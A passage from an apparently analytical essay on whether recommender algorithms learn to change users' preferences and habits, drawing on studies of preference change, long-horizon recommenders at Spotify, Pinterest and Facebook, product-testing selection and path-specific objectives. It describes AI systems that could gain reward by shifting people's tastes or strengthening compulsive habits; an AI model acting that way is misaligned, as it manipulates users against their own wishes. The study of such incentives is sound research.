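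In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) reaches a similar position using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what we want and what we want to want. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate the second kind of desire because clicks and viewing times show little about it. The late-night viewer's clicks, for example, don't show that she would like to lose interest in restoration clips.

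Ashton and Franklin regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. If that is generally true, meta-preferences are a good standard for judging what a feed has done. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change meta-preferences too, which would make later changes to ordinary preferences look legitimate. They don't know how easy this would be.

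### The user who approves of the change

Suppose that in January the late-night viewer watches for forty minutes and thinks thirty would be ideal. By June she watches for eighty and thinks eighty is ideal. Her viewing has doubled, but the gap between her actual and ideal use has shrunk from ten minutes to zero. If the company surveyed her only in June, she would seem satisfied, and if it tracked only the gap, it would conclude that its feed had improved.

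Asking the same question in January and June would show that her ideal had risen by fifty minutes. To find out how much of the rise was due to the feed, researchers would need a comparison group randomly assigned to a different feed. If the average ideal rose by fifty minutes in her group and by five in the comparison group, the feed would account for about forty-five minutes. The feed experiments described earlier mostly tracked political attitudes instead.

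A small field study in *Compass* (2026) collected some of the data such a project would need. Over 62 sessions with 15 people, it measured how much of each person's video feed matched what they had asked to see more of or avoid, and how much of their time they spent on those videos. A larger, longer study could test whether people's viewing moves toward their stated wishes or their wishes move toward what they watch.

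They would also have to survey people who had left, because approval among the remaining users could rise even if nobody's values had changed.

A comparison group could also help researchers judge the change, because its members are a good approximation of what the other users would have been like with a different feed. Researchers could describe the June feed to them and ask whether they would want to spend eighty minutes a night on it. If most said no, while most of the people who had used it said yes, the feed probably caused the approval.

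A change isn't bad just because the viewer would have turned it down in advance, since the viewer who took up chess would have turned that down too. The researchers could give the comparison group the June feed for a few nights and ask again. Quick agreement would suggest that the feed had helped viewers discover something they liked. Continued disagreement would suggest that it had slowly changed their values, though some pleasures also take months to learn.

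### When asking creates the answer

The January survey could itself affect the viewer. If she has never thought about how long she wants to watch, answering "thirty minutes" may lead her to start trying to keep to that limit. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who begins to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. Carroll and colleagues also warn that people asked directly whether an AI system changed their behavior may say yes simply because they tend to agree with what they are asked.

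Choosing can also change what people like. Psychologists have studied this since 1956 with a test in which a person ranks a set of items, chooses between two she ranked close together, and then ranks them all again. The item she chose usually rises and the one she rejected usually falls. Psychologists took this "spread" as evidence that people change their preferences to justify their choices.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that the test can find a spread even in people whose tastes never change. Suppose 100 people hastily rank print A seventh and print B ninth. If they ranked carefully, the 75 who prefer A would put it four places above B, and the 25 who prefer B would put it four places above A. Everyone chooses the print they prefer and then ranks the prints again, this time carefully.

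Among the 75, A goes from two places ahead to four, a spread of two. Among the 25, B goes from two places behind to four ahead, a spread of six. The average spread is (75 × 2 + 25 × 6)/100 = 3 places, although nobody's taste has changed. Over all 100 people, A is still two places ahead on average. The spread appears because the researchers sort people by their choices, which reveal tastes that the first ranking didn't capture.

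In general, let Δ be A's lead in the first ranking and p the share of people who choose A. Let a be A's average lead in the second ranking among people who chose A, and b its average lead among people who chose B. Then

Spread = p(a − Δ) + (1 − p)(Δ − b)

If A's average lead across all users is still Δ, and people who chose A like it more than people who chose B do, then a is larger than Δ and b is smaller than Δ. Both terms are positive, so the test finds a spread.

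However, A's average lead can change when the first ranking is noisy. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though a more limited version holds. Chen and Risen's experiments are therefore better evidence than their proof.

In the first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterward. Between the two rankings, the chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places relative to the rejected one among students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 among those who chose after, which was not a significant difference. The later choice could not have caused the earlier change in rankings, so most of the apparent effect came from the choice reflecting preferences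 the students already had. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The average gain was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after, so choosing may also have changed their preferences.

Later studies support a modest effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the problem and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. But *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) found no effect in a large experiment with real-money lotteries. The researchers randomly made one lottery plainly better than the other, so participants had no difficult choice to justify. They also told participants the exact prizes and odds, which leaves less room for tastes to form than a picture or a video does.

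The same error could easily occur in research on feeds. Suppose a platform asks people to rate restoration clips in January and finds that those who chose to keep watching them rate the clips higher in June. If the January ratings were noisy, these people probably liked the clips more than they had said, so their ratings could rise even if their tastes had stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this error by assigning people to groups at random and comparing the whole groups, regardless of what their members went on to watch. To measure how the January survey itself affects the June ratings, they could also survey a random half of each group only in June.

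### Which preferences should count

Even if people answered every question accurately, researchers would still have to decide which answers matter. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders has no coherent way to do this. The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying those preferences. This justification requires an account of how choices relate to preferences and which preferences affect a person's welfare. Khosrowi and Beck find that most of the field relies on outdated economic theories instead, and they question whether its data contain information about the preferences that matter.

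The criticism fits companies that treat every click as evidence of what the user wants, but it is less fair to the work of Kleinberg et al. and Anwar et al., which explicitly separates what tempts people from what benefits them.

We don't need a complete theory of welfare to know that some feeds are worse than others. If the late-night viewer plans to watch for thirty minutes, regrets watching for eighty and pays for software to lock her phone, then her plans, her regret and her wishes about her own desires are all evidence against the feed. A company could act on such cases without deciding which of these truly measures her welfare.

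But this reply doesn't help when the measures conflict. Suppose she would have rejected the June feed in January but approves of it now. More surveys could show how the feed affected her opinion, but not which opinion should count. A recommender trained on users' latest satisfaction ratings would count the later one. It could then score well by changing what users approve of, so replacing clicks with surveys would not solve the problem by itself.

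## Do optimizers learn to change their users?

A feed can change people without any algorithm having learned to change them. Russell makes the stronger claim that training leads a recommender to pick items because of the change they cause. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. What a feed shows people changes them in ways that last.
2. Some of these changes raise the number that training maximizes.
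3. Training counts results far enough into the future to include that gain.
4. The learning algorithm can detect the gain, even though people's behavior is noisy and better targeting usually brings in more.
5. A recommender in actual use has learned to do this.

Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others. For example, evidence that feeds change people doesn't show that any platform trains its recommender on results from two months later.

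### Changes that happen and changes that pay

Suppose a recommender can fill the late-night viewer's feed with either her usual mix of videos or political commentary. The commentary bores her at first, but after a week of it she starts to like it.

| Feed | Minutes a night, first week | Minutes a night, second week |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 30 | 30 |
| Commentary | 20 | 60 |

A recommender that counts only tonight's viewing will show her the usual mix. One that counts both weeks equally will choose commentary, because 20 + 60 is more than 30 + 30. If her taste did not change, commentary would bring in only 20 + 20, and the recommender would keep showing the usual mix.

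We can call a change in a user's preferences selected if the algorithm would have recommended something else had the change brought no gain. Otherwise, the change is a by-product. A myopic recommender can easily cause by-products. If a viewer likes comedy best, it fills her feed with comedy, and she may come to like comedy even more. The recommender benefits later, but it would have shown her the same videos if her taste had stayed fixed. The myopic recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation shifted users' preferences in this way.

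By-products can do as much harm as selected changes. The distinction still matters in AI safety because a more capable optimizer should get better at finding changes that serve its objective, including ones its designers never thought of.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive to change users is present, revealed or pursued. It is present if changing users would improve the system's performance, revealed if the learning algorithm would respond to it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system acts on it. A myopic algorithm can keep a present incentive from being revealed, and a system may fail to pursue a revealed one because it has too little data or because another behavior performs better.

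### Which changes would pay

The evidence of lasting change is strongest for habits. In the payment experiment, people still used their phones less several weeks after the payments stopped. The evidence for lasting changes in taste or values is much weaker. On X, the algorithm's lasting effect may come largely from the accounts people followed, and the sleep reminders in China may mainly have given the recommender more information about its users.

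Stronger habits also increase engagement directly, since someone with a stronger urge to open an app will open it more often. Russell's own mechanism, in which users become more predictable, is less certain to increase engagement. Predictability helps only if it makes it easier to find things the user will click on, and a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth very little to a platform. More extreme political views might make it easier, but the simulations in which changed users bring in more engagement assume such a link from the start. If a recommender has learned to change people, it seems more likely to have strengthened their habit of returning than to have made their opinions more extreme.

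Users can also benefit when a system's objective accounts for how they change. For example, Google showed fewer ads because people were learning to ignore them.

### How far ahead recommenders look

By 2018, Facebook was using an algorithm that optimized for rewards beyond the next click. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send certain push notifications. For each candidate notification, the system estimated the total future reward from sending it and from dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. The system received a reward when people were active on Facebook and a penalty for each notification. The training data for people who managed Facebook pages covered several weeks.

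The new system increased activity compared with the older one, which had predicted clicks. It may have built a habit of checking the phone, or it may just have sent reminders at better moments. Gauci and colleagues do not test which explanation is correct.

Horizon also had a tool for checking whether a problem needed reinforcement learning. It checked for a feature of the situation that the system's actions affected and that also predicted reward. If there was none, engineers could just estimate the return on each action. This is close to a test of whether the system can increase its reward by changing the user, though the feature could be something as trivial as the number of notifications a person has had that day.

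Most recommenders did not follow Facebook's example quickly. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, write that platforms' algorithms are "almost invariably trained to optimize short-term metrics". The code that X released in January 2026 ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The ranking itself is therefore myopic, although X could still weight likes and replies with later use in mind. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reports that the company left those weights out of the release.

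Many systems that platforms describe as long-term optimize only a little beyond the next recommendation. *RecoMind* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to maximize the value of a whole session. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, it led to 8.85 percent more watches than a recommender that optimized one step at a time. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also optimizes only within a session, and *xMTF* (2025) uses a day's watch time as its long-term measure. Maystre and colleagues mention two earlier systems that multiplied the value of a reward by a discount factor, γ, of 0.4 or 0.9 for each step of delay. By the usual rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ), their horizons were about two and ten recommendations.

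Pinterest has tried to optimize for whether people come back. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that return visits are hard to train on directly because they are rarer than clicks, happen late, and depend only a little on any one recommendation. The company instead looks for behavior within a visit that predicts return, such as saving an image, and rewards recommendations that lead to it. Another Pinterest system, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), rewards recommendations that people save and later return to.

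| Recommender | What training rewards | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| X's feed | Predicted reactions to a post | The next response |
| *RecoMind* | The value of a visit | The end of the session |
| Pinterest's home feed | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | Usually the end of the session |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Returns to saved content | Up to a week |
| Spotify's podcast recommendations | Days on which people return to a show | About two months |

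Spotify's system could reward a recommendation for a habit that takes weeks to form. The session-based systems couldn't, though they could reward one for putting someone in the mood to keep watching.

### Podcasts chosen for the habits they form

Maystre and colleagues built Spotify's system on the idea that recommendations help people most when they lead to a lasting listening habit. For a show the user has never tried, its score is

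Score = chance she tries it × (1 + number of later days she is expected to return to it)

Suppose a listener has a 10 percent chance of trying a comedy show, which she would return to on two days, and a 6 percent chance of trying a history show, which she would return to on nine. The scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so Spotify recommends the history show, whereas a myopic recommender would choose the comedy.

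In one experiment, each user got a single recommendation at the top of the home screen. For 63 percent of users, the methods being compared did not all pick the same show. Among these users, the long-term method led fewer people to try the recommended show than the myopic method did, but people spent 81 percent more time on it over 60 days. A second experiment changed one row of the home screen for nine weeks. In the eighth week, users with the long-term ranking listened to 1.7 percent more podcasts overall.

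Spotify uses a recommender that accepts less engagement now in return for more later, and its designers attribute the gain to habits. This comes closer to Russell's claim than anything else the platforms have published on this question. But a show can also bring people back because it suits tastes they already had. In that case, the recommender has given them information without changing their tastes.

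Spotify's researchers estimated how often people return to each show, using data from everyone who had discovered it, including those who found it by searching. The estimates were almost exactly right for people who were recommended the show, so the recommendation itself doesn't seem to have affected how often they returned. But a daily news podcast may well build a habit in anyone who tries it, however they found it.

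The score also counts only later listening to the same show, so training can reward Spotify's recommender for attaching people to a particular show but not for changing their tastes more broadly. If a crime podcast gave a listener a taste for the whole genre, and she went on to play twenty others, the first show would get no credit for them. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that such indirect effects probably exist but leave them out to keep the system simple.

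*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to newly released shows, using early signs of engagement to predict the 60-day result. Its model treats each user as receiving a single recommendation, so it doesn't plan a sequence of them. But the reward still includes that recommendation's effects on the listener over the next 60 days. An algorithm that doesn't plan ahead can therefore still be rewarded for changing people, as long as its reward arrives late enough to reflect the change.

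### Small gains in noisy data

Spotify's experience gives reason to doubt that an algorithm could notice the benefit of changing a user. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring the long-term effect of one recommendation to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifelong health. The effects of even large, lasting changes to recommendations often can't be distinguished from ordinary variation in people's behavior. In their offline tests, building in assumptions about listening habits cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. A general-purpose algorithm without those assumptions would have great difficulty discovering which recommendations change people profitably.

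Comparisons between whole groups of users are much more sensitive. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on 5 percent of the traffic in the main feed of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 400 million daily users. The new ranking raised time spent in the app by 0.351 percent, or about 25 seconds for someone who uses it two hours a day. It also raised a measure of seven-day retention by 0.048 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.04. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), also from Kuaishou, describes a 0.02 percent gain in retention as highly significant at that scale.

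A company can therefore detect gains that an algorithm learning from individual recommendations could not, and it uses them to decide which version to keep.

### Selection by product testing

Suppose a platform tests several versions of a myopic recommender on separate groups of users for a month, with small differences between versions, such as how much weight they give to comments. One version happens to strengthen its users' urge to come back, so they return more often in the third and fourth weeks. The company adopts that version and starts the next round of tests from it. Over many rounds, the recommender could become good at building habits, even though no algorithm looked ahead and nobody at the company intended it.

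Population-based training worked in much the same way in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. In another experiment, instead of copying successful programs, they used a second algorithm to adjust the myopic one. Together, the two algorithms learned to give up immediate reward for later reward, but only when the second counted reward over more than one step. Likewise, a one-evening product test can't favor a version for the habits it builds over a month.

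Larger populations and more frequent copying made this behavior more common in the simulations. A company that compares a handful of versions over several weeks selects much more slowly.

Pinterest has used such testing to adjust its recommender. Wang and colleagues describe a penalty for images that people open and abandon within a second. At first it improved results on the home feed, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. The team shortened the threshold to half a second for those users and adjusted the size of the penalty. In a month-long test of the revised penalty, the trends were positive for both less active and more active users. More generally, Pinterest sets the weights in its ranking formula outside the ranking model, looking for values that improve retention without changing immediate engagement.

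The revised penalty probably served users well, since users also hid and reported fewer images. Another reward from Wang and colleagues is harder to judge. It gives extra weight in training to engagement with content unlike a user's established interests, because the researchers believe people stay longer if they have more uses for Pinterest. In a test, the share of weekly users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18 percent. Some of these people may have acquired a new interest, while others may have been cooking for years and only now looked up a recipe on Pinterest.

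Even when testing can favor changes in users, better targeting may account for most of what it selects. Suppose the versions' effects on retention vary for two unrelated reasons. Differences in targeting have a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, and differences in how much they change users have a standard deviation of 0.02. If both follow a bell curve, the average share of the winner's lead that comes from changing users is

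0.02² / (0.02² + 0.10²) ≈ 4 percent

If the two standard deviations were equal, the share would be half. A platform could estimate the real figures by ending its tests with a period in which every group sees the same items, as Google did in its ad tests.

### What would show that a system had done it

To show convincingly that a recommender learned to change its users, a study would need to find three things. First, the recommender shows people items they engage with less than the available alternatives. Second, those people later engage more than a comparison group that has the same menu and the same information. Third, the recommender stops showing those items when engineers retrain it without any reward for the later gain. In the example of the late-night viewer, the recommender would go back to her usual mix if it were rewarded only for her engagement in the first week.

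*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Carroll and colleagues, discusses a similar test for whether a system influences people systematically or only by accident. Researchers would change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. If a recommender showed commentary mainly to viewers whose tastes were easy to change, and not to others with the same tastes today, that would also suggest systematic influence.

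Spotify's recommender meets two of these conditions. It picks shows that fewer people try, and it would pick the shows people are most likely to try if its score didn't include predicted return visits. But both would also be true if it only introduced people to shows they were bound to like. Researchers could check by introducing a comparison group to the same shows two months later. If the newcomers immediately listened as often as people who had been listening for two months, the recommender had probably just found a good match. If they took weeks to reach that level, the shows had probably built a habit or a taste.

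None of the platforms' papers reports such a test, so there is no direct evidence that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users, and there is little evidence against it. Carroll and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely monitor a recommender's effects without the company's permission, and that companies have little reason to allow research that could damage their reputation. They conclude that we cannot rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Publishing code helps only a little, because a ranking formula doesn't show whether its weights performed better than others by serving people better or by changing them.

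### Taking away the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train a recommender so that it gains nothing by changing its users. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and if deliberate attempts to influence it could easily do harm. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

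A recommendation can affect later engagement by two paths. It can do so directly, when a person watches what she is offered, or by changing her tastes and so what she watches afterward. Ordinary training rewards the total effect. A path-specific objective leaves out the path through her tastes. To calculate it, designers choose a default policy, such as recommending items at random, and estimate how her tastes would have developed under it. They then score the recommender's choices as if her tastes had developed that way:

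Path-specific score = engagement with the recommender's choices, given the tastes she would have had under the default

If the default for the late-night viewer is her usual mix, her taste for commentary stays low in this calculation. Two weeks of commentary now score 20 + 20 instead of 20 + 60, so the usual mix scores higher. If an election later makes her interested in commentary, the recommender can show her more, but it has no incentive to cause or prevent that change. By contrast, the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation gives a recommender an incentive to keep preferences close to a baseline.

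Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated readers' interest in each topic as delicate but allowed the recommender to benefit from readers' loyalty, assuming that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. They compared three defaults: the site recommended articles at random, readers' favorite topics grew slightly more popular at each step, or interests stayed the same. In 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, without meaningful loss of accuracy. Training took less than 15 percent longer.

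The readers' interests still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender also shows a reader the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift. The method removes the recommender's incentive to change readers' interests but doesn't prevent changes that are by-products of its recommendations.

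Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning it is unlikely to change for the worse unless something is trying to change it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But they describe a case where the method would fail. The content a user finds most interesting, given her present worldview, might also radicalize her, and a recommender with no incentive to radicalize her would still show it to her.

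Designers also face practical difficulties. They have to decide which parts of a person are delicate and find some way to observe them. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't separate those that pass through a user's tastes from the rest, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

Product testing could also bring the incentive back. A company might train its recommender with a path-specific objective and then choose between versions by how many users returned after a month. It could instead give each version a new group of users every day, adapting Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving programs between separate environments, so that no version benefits from people it has changed. But such tests would also miss slow effects like the one Google found with its ads. A platform needs long-run measurements to find out whether it is harming its users,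 but using those measurements to choose between versions can also favor versions that change them.

### Which remedy fits which harm

A recommender can do a lot of harm without learning to change its users. If it shows the late-night viewer the clips she finds hardest to resist, she may lose an hour of sleep every night because of an impulse she has always had. A path-specific objective wouldn't help her, because those clips would get the highest score even with her tastes held fixed. The recommender needs a better account of what she wants. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, for example, uses a 57-question survey about 19 basic values to set the weights for each person's feed.

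If a recommender has learned to change people, designers also need to limit its influence.

| Remedy | If the recommender exploits a fixed impulse | If the recommender has learned to change users |
|---|---|---|
| Use surveys and ratings to infer what people want | Addresses the cause | May fail, because the recommender can gain by changing people's answers |
| Let people set time limits | Helps those who use them | Reduces exposure but leaves the incentive |
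| Train only on the next response | Can leave the problem as it was or make it worse | Removes the incentive from training but not from product testing |
| Use a path-specific objective | Leaves the impulse just as profitable | Removes the incentive from training but leaves by-products |
| Give each test version new users every day | Does little | Weakens selection for changed users but hides slow harms |

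For the same reason, evidence that feeds exploit people's impulses is weak evidence for Russell's claim. If people watch for longer than they intended and pay for software to stop them, the platform has probably chosen a poor measure of what they want. AI safety researchers can fairly cite this failure as an example of a system pursuing the wrong objective, but it doesn't show that an algorithm learned to improve its results by changing its users. Disproving Russell's claim wouldn't show that feeds are harmless, either.

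A critic could reply that this division is too simple, because a recommender can strengthen an impulse and then exploit it. When a platform rewards its recommender for return visits, this may be the easiest kind of change to select for.

The reply is right about habits, so both kinds of remedy could help. If the late-night viewer's urge to pick up her phone has grown but her values haven't changed, she will still say she wants to watch for thirty minutes, so a recommender that considered her answer would have less incentive to keep her up. Removing the reward for strengthening her habit would also help, but only if designers treated the habit as delicate. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, a reader's tendency to return counts as loyalty, which the recommender may freely increase. But a satisfied reader and one who wishes she could stop may both come back every night, and a measure of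 loyalty based on visits would not distinguish them.
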